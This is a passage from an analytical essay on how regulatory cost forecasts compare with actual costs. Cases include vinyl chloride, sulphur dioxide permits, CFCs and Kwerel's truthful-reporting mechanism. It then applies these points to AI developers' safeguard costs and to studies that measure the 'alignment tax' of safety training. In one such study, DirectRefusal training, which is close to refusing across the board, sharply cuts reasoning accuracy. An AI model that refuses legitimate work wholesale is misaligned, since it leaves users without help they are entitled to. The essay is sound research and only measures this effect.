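| Halons | UN technical committee | Disagreement on whether a phase-out was possible | A 1993 forecast that it was |
| Strip mining | Unnamed | $6 to $12 a ton of coal | 50 cents to $1 a ton |
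| Vinyl chloride | OSHA's consultant | $109 million a year | About $20 million a year |
| Sulphur dioxide | Industry and EPA | $1,500 and $750 a ton | Permit price of about $100 a ton |

An agency or its consultant made six of the eleven forecasts. Industry made the forecasts for benzene and car air conditioners, and one of the two for sulphur dioxide.

Three of the later figures do not measure actual costs. The 1991 coke oven figure is another forecast for the same rule, which EPA did not issue until 1993. The 1993 figure for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer, was a forecast for a ban due in 1996. The case of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, contains no costs. Harrington and colleagues object to checking one forecast against another, using industry's forecasts, and ignoring what firms would have done without the rule.

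Some of the actual costs need qualifying too. Steelmakers spent little under OSHA's coke oven standard largely because they did not fully comply with it. The final cotton dust standard was looser than the proposal in some parts of the textile industry, though Goodstein and Hodges say this explains only some of the gap between predicted and actual costs. OSHA had also overstated the number of workers affected, and textile firms were modernising anyway to compete with foreign producers. The later figure for strip mining covers restoration only of the land that eastern companies went on mining. They had moved away from coal where the land was most expensive to restore, so the figure leaves out whatever they lost by abandoning it.

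In 1990 the economist Robert Hahn and a co-author predicted, in a report for the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, that the new clean air law would destroy at least 20,000 jobs, mostly by closing coke ovens. Over nearly seven years, fewer than 7,000 people claimed the law's aid for displaced workers, and none came from a closed coke plant. Claims are an imperfect count of lost jobs, but production of coke and blast-furnace iron also rose, from $1.74 billion in 1992 to $1.95 billion in 1995. Industry's consultants seem to have exaggerated the job losses, but EPA may have underestimated the cost of its coke oven rule. The agency's estimate had fallen by a factor of ten or more, and Harrington and colleagues list the unit cost it finally used in 1993 as too low. Early signs suggested that the rule was adding to a rise in imported coke.

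That leaves little evidence in the list about industry's own claims. The benzene forecast has no later figure, only the statement that a change of chemicals "virtually eliminated control costs". The sulphur dioxide forecast has a permit price, which measures something different from a firm's costs. Only the car makers' forecast has a later figure in the same unit. The lowest cost they forecast was higher than the highest later estimate, and their forecast was between about 1.6 and 30 times the later estimate, depending on which ends of the two ranges one compares.

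The evidence against industry's forecasts comes mainly from five rules in Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett, the price comparisons for 17 vehicle and fuel rules, and the negotiations that Bailey and colleagues studied. All of these suggest that industry overestimates costs more often than it underestimates them, and by more than agencies do. But there are too few cases, and they measure cost in too many ways, to justify reducing industry's forecasts by a standard amount.

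### Vinyl chloride

Vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, causes a rare liver cancer. In 1974 OSHA proposed limiting it to one part per million in workplace air. OSHA's consultant estimated that producers of the gas would have to spend $22 million a year to reach two to five parts per million, and PVC makers $87 million a year to reach 10 to 15. The consultant thought nobody could reach one part per million. The president of Firestone's plastics division warned that such a limit would put the industry "on a collision course with economic disaster".

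OSHA adopted the limit anyway. Several years later, researchers at the Wharton School estimated that the two sectors together had spent about $20 million a year, less than a fifth of what the consultant had expected them to spend on much weaker limits. Harrington and colleagues, who relied on OTA's review, put the direct cost at 20 to 25 per cent of the prediction. PVC prices rose by about 6 per cent, but the forecast was too high even counting the price increases as a cost.

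The main reason was a new way of "stripping" PVC resin, which one company began selling within a year of the rule. It exposed workers to less vinyl chloride and was also a better way of making the resin. The consultant had estimated the cost of equipment that already existed, so the estimate could not have included this process.

The case is good evidence against the consultant's forecast and against the claim that the limit was impossible to meet. It is weaker evidence about industry's cost figures, because Firestone predicted disaster without giving one. A regulator can't discount a claim like Firestone's the way it could halve a £40 million estimate, because there is no figure to reduce.

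### Sulphur dioxide permits

Coal-burning power stations emit sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. A 1990 American law required utilities, from 1995, to hold a permit for every ton they emitted, and let them buy and sell the permits. A utility that can cut a ton for less than the price of a permit will do so and sell the spare permit, so the permit price is a rough measure of what it costs to remove one more ton.

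While the government was designing the market, industry's estimates ran as high as $1,500 a ton and EPA predicted $750. Permits traded for $100 to $170 in 1995. Goodstein and Hodges give a 1997 price of around $100, while Harrington and colleagues give $75 for that year and about $150 by early 1999. People usually compare $1,500 with $100 and conclude that industry exaggerated fifteenfold.

But the permit price is the cost of the last ton removed, which may be far from the average cost. Suppose a utility can remove its first thousand tons for $20 each, its second thousand for $60 each and a third thousand for $100 each. If permits sell for just over $100, it removes all three thousand, at an average of $60 a ton. Multiplying the price by the number of tons would overstate the total cost by about two-thirds.

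The permit price can also be far below the cost of removing a ton. Suppose another utility has built a scrubber, a device that washes sulphur dioxide out of the exhaust gas. Construction cost $250 for each ton the scrubber will ever remove, and running it costs $70 a ton. Because the $250 is already spent, the utility will keep running the scrubber as long as permits cost more than $70, and the permits it sells help to push the price down. Permits may then trade at $100 even though each ton cost $320 to remove.

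In the first phase of the programme, utilities built many expensive scrubbers and cut their emissions early so that they could save permits for later years. Harrington and colleagues judged that the forecast unit cost had been too high but the forecast total cost about right. When Simpson tested agencies for bias, he left out forecasts that could be compared only with permit prices, because he wanted figures that included the investment and the number of plants affected.

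Goodstein and Hodges recognise part of the problem, noting that the low price partly reflected an unexpectedly large supply of permits. They put the real cost at between a quarter and a half of EPA's forecast, which implies roughly $190 to $375 a ton. By that estimate, industry's highest forecast was still four to eight times the real cost.

The two main causes of the lower cost were better technology for removing sulphur and unexpectedly cheap transport of low-sulphur coal from the western states to power stations further east. Railway deregulation and economies of scale made the transport cheap, so many utilities could switch to that coal instead of installing scrubbers. The economist Dallas Burtraw estimated that railway deregulation and other developments unrelated to EPA's rules would have cut emissions by about two million tons anyway. The forecasters counted those tons as reductions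 the rule would have to achieve, a quantity error that inflated the expected benefit as well as the cost.

Engineering improvements accounted for the rest. Forecasters had assumed that scrubbers would remove 80 to 85 per cent of the sulphur dioxide and work about 85 per cent of the time. In practice both figures were about 95 per cent. A scrubber therefore removed about 90 per cent of a plant's sulphur dioxide over a year instead of about 70, which on its own would reduce the cost per ton by between a fifth and a quarter. Scrubber prices also fell by half between 1990 and 1995. Engineers had expected older boilers to handle only 5 per cent low-sulphur coal in their fuel mixture, but after experiments and small modifications some burned 40 per cent.

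Even this division is imprecise. Cheap western coal gave utilities a reason to try new blends, and competition from that coal helped lower the price of scrubbers. Analysts also give some credit to the permit market, which let a utility profit from every extra ton of sulfur dioxide it removed.

### The CFC phase-out

Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, foam, solvents and car air conditioners. Governments agreed to restrict them in the Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987. The research organisation RAND had forecast the cost in May 1986, and EPA published its own forecast in August 1988. James Hammitt, an economist who had worked on the problem, later compared both forecasts with what happened in the market.

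The American government limited CFC sales by issuing fewer and fewer permits. The price rose as the supply shrank, and Hammitt took each price as the cost of giving up one more kilogram. By this standard RAND's forecast was too high overall, although it was accurate for CFC-113, a solvent. EPA's forecast was too low, but the more pessimistic of its two scenarios was about right for the cuts of 40 to 60 per cent achieved in 1990 and 1991. Hammitt attributes part of the error to a later decision to speed up the phase-out.

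EPA's 1988 analysis therefore appears in the literature as both an overestimate and an underestimate. It put the cost of halving production within ten years at $3.55 a kilogram. Goodstein and Hodges compare that figure with the 1993 forecast of $2.45 for ending production altogether by 1996, which is about 30 per cent less for a stricter target. But EPA's figure looks too high only beside that later forecast, and it was below the prices that buyers paid in the early 1990s.

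In 1993 car makers said that the new rules on CFCs would add $650 to $1,200 to the price of a car, but by 1997 the estimated cost was $40 to $400. By then most new American cars used a substitute refrigerant, HFC-134a, which nobody knew how to produce commercially in 1986. New compounds also replaced CFC-11 in some kinds of foam, and most users of CFC-113 switched solvents or redesigned their processes to need less solvent. The telecommunications company Nortel spent $1 million on new cleaning equipment and saved $4 million on waste disposal and CFC purchases, but one company's savings don't show the average result.

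Hammitt notes that companies worked hard to find alternatives during the two years EPA spent writing its rule. If the restrictions had taken effect in 1986, the cost might have been close to RAND's forecast. Not every firm had a reason to exaggerate the cost. The chemical company Du Pont owned patents on several promising substitutes, so it may have seen the phase-out as a chance to gain market share.

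### The 2012 mercury rule

In 2011 EPA estimated that its new limits on mercury and other toxic pollution from coal-fired power stations, published the following year, would cost $9.6 billion a year. After the Supreme Court told the agency to consider the cost, EPA reviewed its estimate and came to believe it had been billions of dollars too high.

*(Mis)Estimating Regulatory Costs*, an article on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, describes three outside estimates. One was $2 billion a year, about a fifth of EPA's forecast. The Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' trade association, estimated slightly more. The third was roughly $1.2 billion, about an eighth of the forecast. The regulator, the industry and independent experts all agreed that the forecast was too high, which is unusual.

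They could not determine its exact size. Many coal plants closed after the rule took effect, but fracking was also lowering the price of natural gas, so some of those plants would have closed anyway. Others complied without the expensive equipment that EPA had assumed in its model. EPA said it would need to know how each plant ran, what fuel it burned and how it operated its pollution controls, for hundreds of generating units where decisions about one affected the others.

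Some plants closed because gas was cheap, so fewer had to comply than predicted. This quantity error lowers the rule's benefit along with its cost. Only cheaper methods of compliance would justify lowering the predicted cost alone, and the published totals do not separate the savings from those methods from the savings due to plant closures.

### Rules that cost more than predicted

Goodstein and Hodges also give two large underestimates, the first of which concerns sewage. When Congress passed the Clean Water Act in 1972, EPA estimated that the country needed $12.6 billion for secondary treatment, the stage at which bacteria break down the waste. According to the American Enterprise Institute, spending on sewage treatment from 1972 to 1981 exceeded $160 billion, nearly 13 times as much. The two figures probably cover different things, since the estimate was for one kind of plant and the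 later figure appears to include all spending on sewage treatment, some of which would have happened without the Act. Consumer prices also roughly doubled over the period. Still, these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The other is Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up land contaminated with hazardous waste. Congress created it in 1980 after the discovery that homes and a school at Love Canal, in Niagara Falls, stood on or beside a chemical dump. People expected it to deal with a handful of similar places. By 1997 it covered far more than a thousand sites, and clean-ups had cost on average 44 per cent more than planned. That overrun was an error in unit cost. The error in quantity, the number of sites, was much larger, but each extra site also meant cleaner land.

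In 1992 EPA designed a stricter programme for testing cars' exhaust and requiring owners to repair those that failed. It expected the programme to cover 56 million vehicles, but only four states had adopted it when Harrington and colleagues wrote. A study of Arizona's programme found that repairs cost slightly more than EPA had predicted and reduced emissions by far less. If repairs cost 10 per cent more than forecast and achieved a third of the expected reduction, each ton would cost 3.3 times the forecast, an error that would not be visible from the repair bills alone. Harrington and colleagues point out that the programme started long after its 1992 deadline and still cost more than predicted, so extra time does not always make a rule cheaper.

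The brake lamp, which Harrington and colleagues left out of their sample, is the best documented case in which industry's cost estimate was closer than the agency's. In 1982 NHTSA estimated that an extra brake light, mounted high in the centre of the rear window, would cost car buyers between $4.13 and $7.07, while industry estimated $8 to $17. NHTSA later calculated the cost from the parts that manufacturers had fitted and arrived at about $9, which was above its own range and near the bottom of industry's. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published a price increase of $27 for the same lamp, but it took its figures directly from the manufacturers.

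NADA, the American car dealers' association, and its truck division claim a much larger underestimate. They studied EPA's emission rules for trucks built between 2004 and 2010 and concluded that the rules had cost two to five times EPA's forecast. Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, reported a total increase of more than $21,000 a truck, compared with EPA's estimate of $5,000. The researchers took their figures from manufacturers' invoices, many of which listed emission charges separately. Some Volvo invoices included a surcharge of $7,500 for the 2007 rule.

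The dealers published these findings while opposing new fuel economy rules, and a surcharge is a price, which may be more than the manufacturer spent. But Anderson and Sherwood's evidence for earlier vehicle rules also consists of prices, so anyone who accepts their finding that EPA overestimated has no good reason to reject the dealers' study for using them. Only the manufacturers' cost records could resolve the matter, and the firms keep those confidential.

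### Prevention and clean-up

Goodstein and Hodges think that governments underestimate the cost of cleaning up existing pollution, but that preventing pollution is "almost certain" to cost much less than people expect. They reason, plausibly, that a firm that must reduce its emissions can change its product or invent a different process, whereas a contaminated field has to be cleaned.

"Almost certain" is too strong for the prevention half of the claim. EPA's 1993 coke oven rule cut emissions at the source, and Harrington and colleagues list its unit cost as an underestimate. They say the same of OSHA's lead standard, which was meant to keep lead out of the air workers breathed. Vehicle inspection and the truck rules also targeted pollution at the exhaust. The agencies' unit cost estimates were too low for six of the 18 federal rules that Harrington and colleagues list, or a third, and all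 of them were meant to prevent harm.

The clean-up half relies on only two cases, sewage and Superfund, which is very little evidence. The categories are also hard to separate, because a sewage works treats water that is already dirty, but before it reaches the river. A scrubber likewise removes sulphur dioxide that a furnace has already produced, and scrubbers did better than forecasters expected.

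Who paid may also explain these cases. Taxpayers financed the sewage works and much of the Superfund programme, while private firms paid for most of the rules that turned out cheaper than predicted. IVM and Ecologic report anecdotal evidence that governments tend to underestimate the cost of public works and overestimate what private firms will pay to comply. Harrington and colleagues think this is because the people involved have different interests. An agency and its building contractors both want the project to go ahead, and neither gains from drawing attention to a rising bill, but a regulated firm will complain if the agency's estimate is too low.

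They also give reason to doubt that invention explains most of the savings. If new technology regularly makes pollution control cheaper than expected, it should do the same for railways and power stations, but it rarely does. In a study of eight American cities, for example, planners had greatly underestimated the cost of new rail lines and overestimated how many people would use them.

The scope of a forecast also matters. Harrington and colleagues observe that people who think costs exceed forecasts are usually thinking of whole programmes, while people who think costs fall below forecasts are usually thinking of single rules. A programme can expand after Congress approves it, as Superfund did, but a limit on one chemical in one industry has less room to expand.

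Sorting the cases by who pays doesn't work perfectly either. An older study of federal water projects, which were public works, found a tendency to overestimate construction costs. Private car makers fitted the extra brake light, and the agency underestimated its cost. The loan programme for sewage works that Morgenstern reviewed was both public and a form of clean-up, so both theories predict an underestimate, but the government overestimated the cost in all four states.

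## Why cost predictions miss, and in which direction

When a rule costs less than predicted, firms may have found a cheaper way to comply, or the prediction may have been too high from the start. Sometimes the agency changed the rule in between, so the predicted and actual costs are for different rules. A regulator who wants to discount a cost claim needs to tell these cases apart. An inflated estimate was wrong when the firm gave it, but if someone later invented a cheaper method, the firm may have honestly estimated what compliance would have cost at the time.

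### Cheaper ways to comply

Agencies usually base their cost estimates on existing technology. Harrington and colleagues explain that regulators often have to show how firms could meet a rule, so they can't rely on future inventions. When a better method appears, as it did for PVC, the rule costs less than estimated.

Some savings require no invention. American officials once expected a limit on hexachlorobenzene, a toxic chemical, to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. After the limit took effect, farmers lost three cows, having taken steps to protect their herds.

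Equipment also gets cheaper as manufacturers gain experience and sell more of it. *Ex-post estimates of costs to business of EU environmental legislation* (Oosterhuis, Monier and colleagues, 2006) collects Dutch figures on how fast this happens. The cost of removing sulphur from power station exhaust fell by 4 to 10 per cent a year, and the cost of catalytic converters by 9 to 10.5 per cent. An agency that uses today's price for equipment firms will buy in five years will overestimate the cost by about 23 per cent if the price falls by 4 per cent a year, and by about 69 per cent if it falls by 10 per cent. Agencies could not have allowed for the new PVC process in advance, but they can allow for a steady trend like this, so an estimate that ignores it is too high from the start.

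Unit cost estimates can also be too low because expected technology doesn't arrive, as happened with OSHA's 1978 lead standard. OSHA had new smelting methods in mind, but the only American smelter using one of them went bankrupt in the mid-1980s, and another method was still "on the horizon" years later.

Delaying a rule lowers its actual cost by giving firms time to look for alternatives, as seems to have happened with CFCs. Harrington and colleagues describe a familiar sequence in which an industry protests that a rule will bankrupt it, the agency postpones the rule, and the eventual cost is far below the industry's figure. Critics then accuse the industry of exaggerating, but the rule might have cost about what the industry said if the agency had imposed it at once. The protest can help lower the cost by delaying the rule. If a developer says a screen would cost £40 million next January,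 and an auditor finds that it cost £20 million when the rule took effect two years later, both figures may be correct.

### Estimates that are too high from the start

Agencies often soften a rule between proposing it and issuing it. They may exempt part of an industry or allow more time to comply, sometimes only days before publication and without consulting their own economists. Morgenstern and a co-author found cost-saving changes in all 12 rules they examined for a 1997 paper. Harrington and colleagues believe that many final estimates miss these changes, though they know of no formal study. An estimate that misses them is right for the proposed rule but too high for the final one. The final rule usually achieves less too, so the benefit falls along with the cost, as with a quantity error.

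Agencies also tend to estimate the highest plausible cost instead of the average. EPA's office for industrial water pollution routinely aimed for an upper limit. An agency that underestimates the cost risks embarrassment and may lose in court, while an overestimate rarely causes it trouble. Many American pollution laws also require the agency to identify an available technology that meets the standard, and the agency bases its estimate on that technology. Suppose it picks a filter that costs £12 million per plant, but half the plants can comply by changing a raw material for £8 million. The average cost is then £10 million, and no plant pays more than the agency predicted. The agency's choice of technology affects only the estimate, because firms would have chosen the cheaper option anyway.

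Reliance on the industry's data also tends to raise estimates, and even the outside contractors who write cost studies often hire former industry employees. The figures can be too high without anyone lying. A firm's analyst pricing a rule that may never take effect will probably quote for standard equipment, because a cleverer solution would take months of engineering. Oosterhuis and colleagues found "little evidence" that European firms knowingly supplied biased estimates, although firms facing uncertainty tended to give high ones.

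*The Unbearable Lightness of Regulatory Costs* (Ackerman, 2006) summarises further causes identified by the legal scholar Thomas McGarity and the economist Ruth Ruttenberg. Estimates can be too high because some firms count other equipment they upgraded at the same time as a cost of the rule, or because agencies sometimes compare a new rule with no regulation at all and so include the cost of older rules. They can also be too low, for example because sellers of pollution equipment quote low prices to win a new market or because analysts don't allow enough for things going wrong. McGarity and Ruttenberg think the causes of overestimates are stronger overall.

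Indirect costs leave the most room for exaggeration. When the European Union was preparing REACH, a law that makes chemical companies register their products and test them for safety, a German industry federation commissioned a study from the consultants Arthur D. Little. Ackerman, who directed a competing study for the Nordic governments, reports that the two studies' figures for registration and testing were fairly close. But Arthur D. Little added indirect costs, such as slower innovation and lower output, that came to about 650 times the direct costs. Ackerman knew of no government, academic or campaign group study with a ratio above about six. The indirect costs depended on a model of how firms would react, so they were harder to check than the direct costs, which could be compared with the price of a laboratory test.

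One of Ackerman's objections is mistaken, at least as he states it. The consultants assumed that each effect of the law cut output by some percentage and compounded the cuts, so cuts of 10 and 20 per cent left 72 per cent of the original output. Ackerman says that doubling one of the cuts would double the whole estimate, but in his own example, doubling the 10 per cent cut raises the total loss from 28 to 36 per cent. The estimate was large because of the size and number of the assumed cuts. Compounding them gives a slightly smaller loss than adding them.

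Finally, firms complain when an agency's estimate is too low, but when it is too high, hardly anyone has both the information and a reason to object. A study of EPA's water pollution rules in the 1970s found that industry made nearly all the comments on specific costs, while environmental groups commented rarely and in general terms. Suppose an agency's honest mistakes leave 50 of its estimates too high and 50 too low, and firms persuade it to correct half of the low ones. It then publishes 50 overestimates and 25 underestimates.

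### What a firm gains by misreporting its costs

Economists have also studied deliberate misreporting, mostly as a question of incentives. According to Caffera and Stranlund, who later extended his work, Evan Kwerel showed in 1977 that a firm gains by understating its costs if the regulator will charge for each ton of pollution, and by overstating them if the regulator will issue a limited number of licences to pollute.

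An example with two firms shows why. Without regulation, firm A would emit 18 tons a year and firm B 12 tons. Each firm can remove its first ton for £1, its second for £2, and so on. The first ton the firms emit between them does £1 of harm, the second £2, and so on. The regulator knows the harm but not the firms' costs. Ideally each firm removes ten tons, leaving ten in total, because removing another would cost £11 and prevent only £10 of harm.

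The regulator could reach this result with a charge of £10 a ton. A would spend £55 on removing ten tons and £80 on the charge for its other eight, a total of £135. But suppose A claims its costs are a third of their true level. The regulator concludes that a lower charge will be enough and sets it at £6. A then removes six tons for £21 and pays £72 for the other twelve, a total of £93.

Now suppose the regulator instead sells licences that each allow one ton. If both firms tell the truth, it sells 10, the price settles at £10, and A again pays £135. If A claims its costs are twice what they really are, the regulator concludes that clean-up is expensive and sells 12. The extra licences lower the price to £9, and A pays only £126.

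Kwerel's scheme combines licences with a promise to buy back any that firms do not use. The regulator announces beforehand that it will sell licences up to the point where the firms' reported cost of removing one more ton equals the harm from that ton. The buy-back price will equal that cost.

| What firm A reports | Licences sold | Buy-back price | Market price | Tons emitted | A's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
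| Its true costs | 10 | £10 | £10 | 10 | £135 |
| Twice its true costs | 12 | £12 | £12 | 6 | £150 |
| A third of its true costs | 6 | £6 | £12 | 6 | £150 |

If A exaggerates its costs, the regulator sells 12 licences and offers £12 for any left over. No firm will sell a licence to another for less than £12, so the price can't fall to £9. Each firm removes tons until the next would cost more than £12, and the firms return six licences. If A understates its costs, the regulator sells only six licences. The firms need more than that, so they bid the price up to £12, and the low buy-back price does nothing to reduce it. Either lie raises the market price, so A pays least when it tells the truth.

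Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1980) point out in *On Imperfect Information and Optimal Pollution Control* that the scheme assumes a competitive market for licences, and so a large number of firms. With only two firms, each would try to influence the price. A firm also does best by reporting truthfully only if it expects the others to do the same. If B reported double its costs, A would do best by reporting two-thirds of its own, so that the two false reports cancelled out.

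The firms must also pay a fair market price for their licences. Montero (2006) proves in *A Simple Auction Mechanism for the Optimal Allocation of the Commons* that if the regulator gives the licences away, firms will exaggerate as much as they can. If the regulator in the example gave each firm half the licences, A would pay £85 if it told the truth and £78 if it doubled its reported costs. But in an auction, firms may bid low to keep the price down and then sell the licences back at a profit.

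Caffera and Stranlund describe a simpler check, proposed by the economist Bulckaen, that requires a firm to cut its pollution by as much as its reported costs imply. A firm that reported a third of its true costs to get the £6 charge would have to remove all 18 of its tons, at a cost of £171. A smaller lie would still save the firm money, so the requirement limits understatement but doesn't end it.

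Most safety rules order firms to meet a requirement, rather than using a charge or a market. In an example from the textbook chapter *Compliance Costs, Uncertainty, and Information*, two firms are allowed to emit a total of 84 tonnes, and the cheapest way to divide this is 25 tonnes for the firm with low costs and 59 for the firm with high costs. If the regulator sets limits this way, a firm gains by appearing to have high costs, because it will be allowed to emit more. This is the usual reason for expecting industry to exaggerate its costs.

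The incentive to overstate costs can reverse if a rule hurts a firm's competitors more than the firm itself. Supporting such a rule is an example of what the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman called raising rivals' costs in the 1980s. Suppose a rule adds £1 per customer to one company's costs and £4 to its rival's, and the market price rises by £3. The first company earns £2 more per customer, so it wants the rule and has reason to tell the regulator that compliance is cheap. According to Oosterhuis and colleagues, the companies that led in developing CFC substitutes opposed restrictions on CFCs until they had the substitutes, then encouraged the restrictions.

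### Promoters of public projects

Unlike most regulated firms, people who want the government to pay for a project have an incentive to underestimate its cost. Robert Moses, who shaped New York's public works from the 1920s to the 1960s, used low estimates to win quick approval, according to his biographer Robert Caro. Once building had begun, he raised the figure, often several times over, and legislators paid because they had already committed themselves. The French company that dug a canal through Panama in the 1880s first underestimated the work through an honest mistake, as its engineers expected conditions like those at Suez. When the scale of the work became clear, the company's leaders refused to revise the estimate because they feared its share price would collapse.

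Public projects can also cost more than predicted without any dishonesty. Suppose a planner must choose between two designs that would each cost £10 million, and each estimate is equally likely to be £2 million too high or £2 million too low. The planner picks the design with the lower estimate, which is £8 million three times out of four and £12 million otherwise. The chosen estimate averages £9 million, even though each estimate was unbiased. Economists call this the winner's curse, and Harrington and colleagues see no reason it wouldn't also affect regulators who choose the cheapest-looking way to meet a standard.

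These cases suggest that cost estimates tend to err in the direction that suits the estimator. Moses wanted approval and estimated low, while a firm facing an order wants it weakened and estimates high. Honest mistakes can follow the same pattern, because people look hardest for the errors that would hurt them. But the overestimates for federal water projects seem to have come from technical mistakes.

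### AI developers and their two audiences

None of this evidence concerns AI, so applying it to AI developers is an inference from their incentives. A developer selling a chatbot to banks or hospitals gains by telling them that its safeguards cost little and don't make it less useful. If a regulator then proposes requiring developers to screen out dangerous requests, the same developer gains by saying that the screen will block legitimate questions and drive customers away. This can happen without anyone lying, because the sales team and the lawyers may each choose the test results that help their case.

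The two statements can also both be true, because customers hear about safeguards already in the product, which probably cost the least to add, while the regulator hears about a further one. They conflict only if they concern the same safeguard, model and kind of cost. If a developer tells hospitals that its biology filter almost never blocks a legitimate question, and tells the regulator that a rule requiring the same filter would drive away thousands of customers, at least one claim is probably wrong.

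The direction of the error also depends on the rule and on what the developer already does. A developer that already runs an effective screen may want the law to require one, because its rivals would have to build theirs, and so may call the screen cheap. Kwerel's analysis suggests that developers would understate the cost of preventing dangerous answers if a regulator planned to charge them for each one and to base the charge on the costs they reported.

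### Software that is revised every few months

The errors that come from how governments make rules should affect AI cost estimates in much the same way. Legislators can soften an AI rule after someone has estimated its cost. Developers will complain about estimates that are too low, and few outsiders will be able to show that one is too high. AI development is also fast, so if a rule takes two years to pass, the developer may have withdrawn the model behind the estimate before the rule takes effect.

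Analysts probably depend more on the industry's data for AI, because the developer holds the records of which requests its filter blocked and which customers left. Oosterhuis and colleagues also distinguish "end-of-pipe" equipment, added to an existing process, from changes to the process itself. The cost of added equipment is fairly easy to measure, but to estimate the cost of a redesigned process, an analyst has to compare it with a version the firm never built. A filter on a chatbot's answers resembles added equipment. Safety training is closer to a redesign, because it changes the model itself and its cost doesn't appear on an invoice.

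Estimates of a rule's maximum cost depend on how the regulator writes it. If the rule requires a particular screening method, the regulator will probably estimate the cost of that method, and developers who find a cheaper one will pay less. If the rule only requires a result, such as a low rate of dangerous answers, there may be no established method whose cost the regulator can estimate, so nobody can be sure that an estimate is an upper limit.

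The effects of innovation and delay are harder to apply to AI. Developers can change software much faster than a utility can rebuild a power station, so a few months' delay may save as much as years did for CFCs. But the Dutch rates of falling cost are for physical equipment and can't be used to discount software costs. Unlike scrubbers, AI safeguards also have to stop people who try to get round them, and each new model may be able to do things that the old filter was never built to catch. The cost per request could fall while the developer keeps paying to rebuild the safeguard, and an estimate based on a single version would then be too low.

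## Experiments that measure what safety training costs a model

Safety training changes the model itself, so researchers estimate its cost by giving a model the same test before and after the training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the alignment tax as the difference between the two scores:

tax = Φ(θ₀, D) − Φ(θ₁, D)

Here θ₀ is the model's parameters before safety training (the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts), θ₁ is its parameters afterwards, D is a set of test questions and Φ is the score on them. The researchers gave extra safety training to Qwen2.5-7B, a small model whose parameters the Chinese company Alibaba has published. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 64.33 to 51.94 per cent, a tax of 12.39 points. If the score had risen, the tax would have been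 negative.

### Baseline, test and training method

The choices of starting model, test and training method can each change the formula's result, sometimes from a loss to a gain.

The measured effect of safety training depends on which earlier version of the model is used for comparison. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested one model at three stages. It averaged 40.76 per cent on three mathematics and science tests before it was trained to reason step by step, 63.40 per cent after that training, and 56.31 per cent after safety training as well. Safety training therefore lowered the average by 7.09 points. Comparing the final model with the first version would instead show a gain of 15.55 points, because it would include the effect of the reasoning training. Developers don't always train for safety separately. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the reasoning model R1, says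 the model's final training stage aimed to improve helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together, so comparing the model before and after that stage would not isolate the effect of safety training.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues define their baseline as a model that has had only its initial training on a large body of text, but their results start from the version Alibaba released, which already follows instructions and refuses some harmful requests. Their 12.39 points are therefore the loss from adding more safety training to a finished model, which is closer to how HSE counts costs.

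The measured loss depends just as much on the test. In the same experiment, Qwen2.5-7B lost only 0.41 points on a test of whether a model prefers helpful, honest and harmless answers. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B lost 24.03 points on IFEval but gained 4.04 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Two common ways of training a model to be safe are supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns to favour the better of two answers. On the instruction-following test IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B lost 7.03 points with supervised fine-tuning, 1.11 with DPO and 12.39 with both in sequence. DPO also improved safety the least, so these losses mean little without the matching safety gains. On StrongReject, a test of harmful requests where a higher score means a safer model, the model's score rose from 44.83 to 63.60 with DPO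 and to 95.53 with both methods.

Some definitions of the safety tax don't allow for gains in performance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as the phenomenon that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets the tax to zero whenever the score rises. Suppose safety training changes four test scores by −4, +4, −2 and +2 points. The average change is zero, but the SAVeR² rule gives taxes of 4, 0, 2 and 0, which average 1.5. An average of figures calculated this way will show a loss if any score falls, even when gains on other tests offset it.

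### Forgetting under human feedback

Much of the early work concerned reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is trained to score well with the second. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, studied RLHF with OpenLLaMA-3B, a three-billion-parameter model. They first trained it to follow instructions, which gave them a baseline. Then, in each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts and was trained on the answer to each prompt that the second model scored highest.

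As the rounds went on, the second model gave the answers higher scores, while the first model got steadily worse at translating French and at reading comprehension. Its common-sense scores rose at first and then fell, so a researcher who stopped early would have reported a gain on those tests. Lin and colleagues attribute the losses to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites parameters that older skills depend on.

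The results are mainly of historical interest, since the model was tiny even by 2023 standards. The training data also rewarded both helpfulness and harmlessness, so the experiment can't show how much of the forgetting came from safety training.

### Reasoning models

In *Safety Tax*, Huang and colleagues studied models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. Their main example was s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training an Alibaba model on worked solutions. This training made the model much better at mathematics and science but less safe. It gave harmful answers to 60.4 per cent of 1,000 harmful questions, up from 16.7 per cent before the training.

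Huang and colleagues then tried two sets of 1,000 safety examples, training for five passes over each. In the first set, DirectRefusal, every example contains the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. The second, SafeChain, contains long and varied reasoning that ends in a refusal. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on AIME24 (a mathematics competition), GPQA and MATH500, and the percentage of harmful answers.

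| Version of the model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |

Safety training with DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered accuracy by 30.91 points, leaving the model less accurate than before it learned to reason. SafeChain eliminated about half the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7.09 points. That is 0.24 points of accuracy lost for each point of reduction in harmful answers, compared with 0.52 for DirectRefusal.

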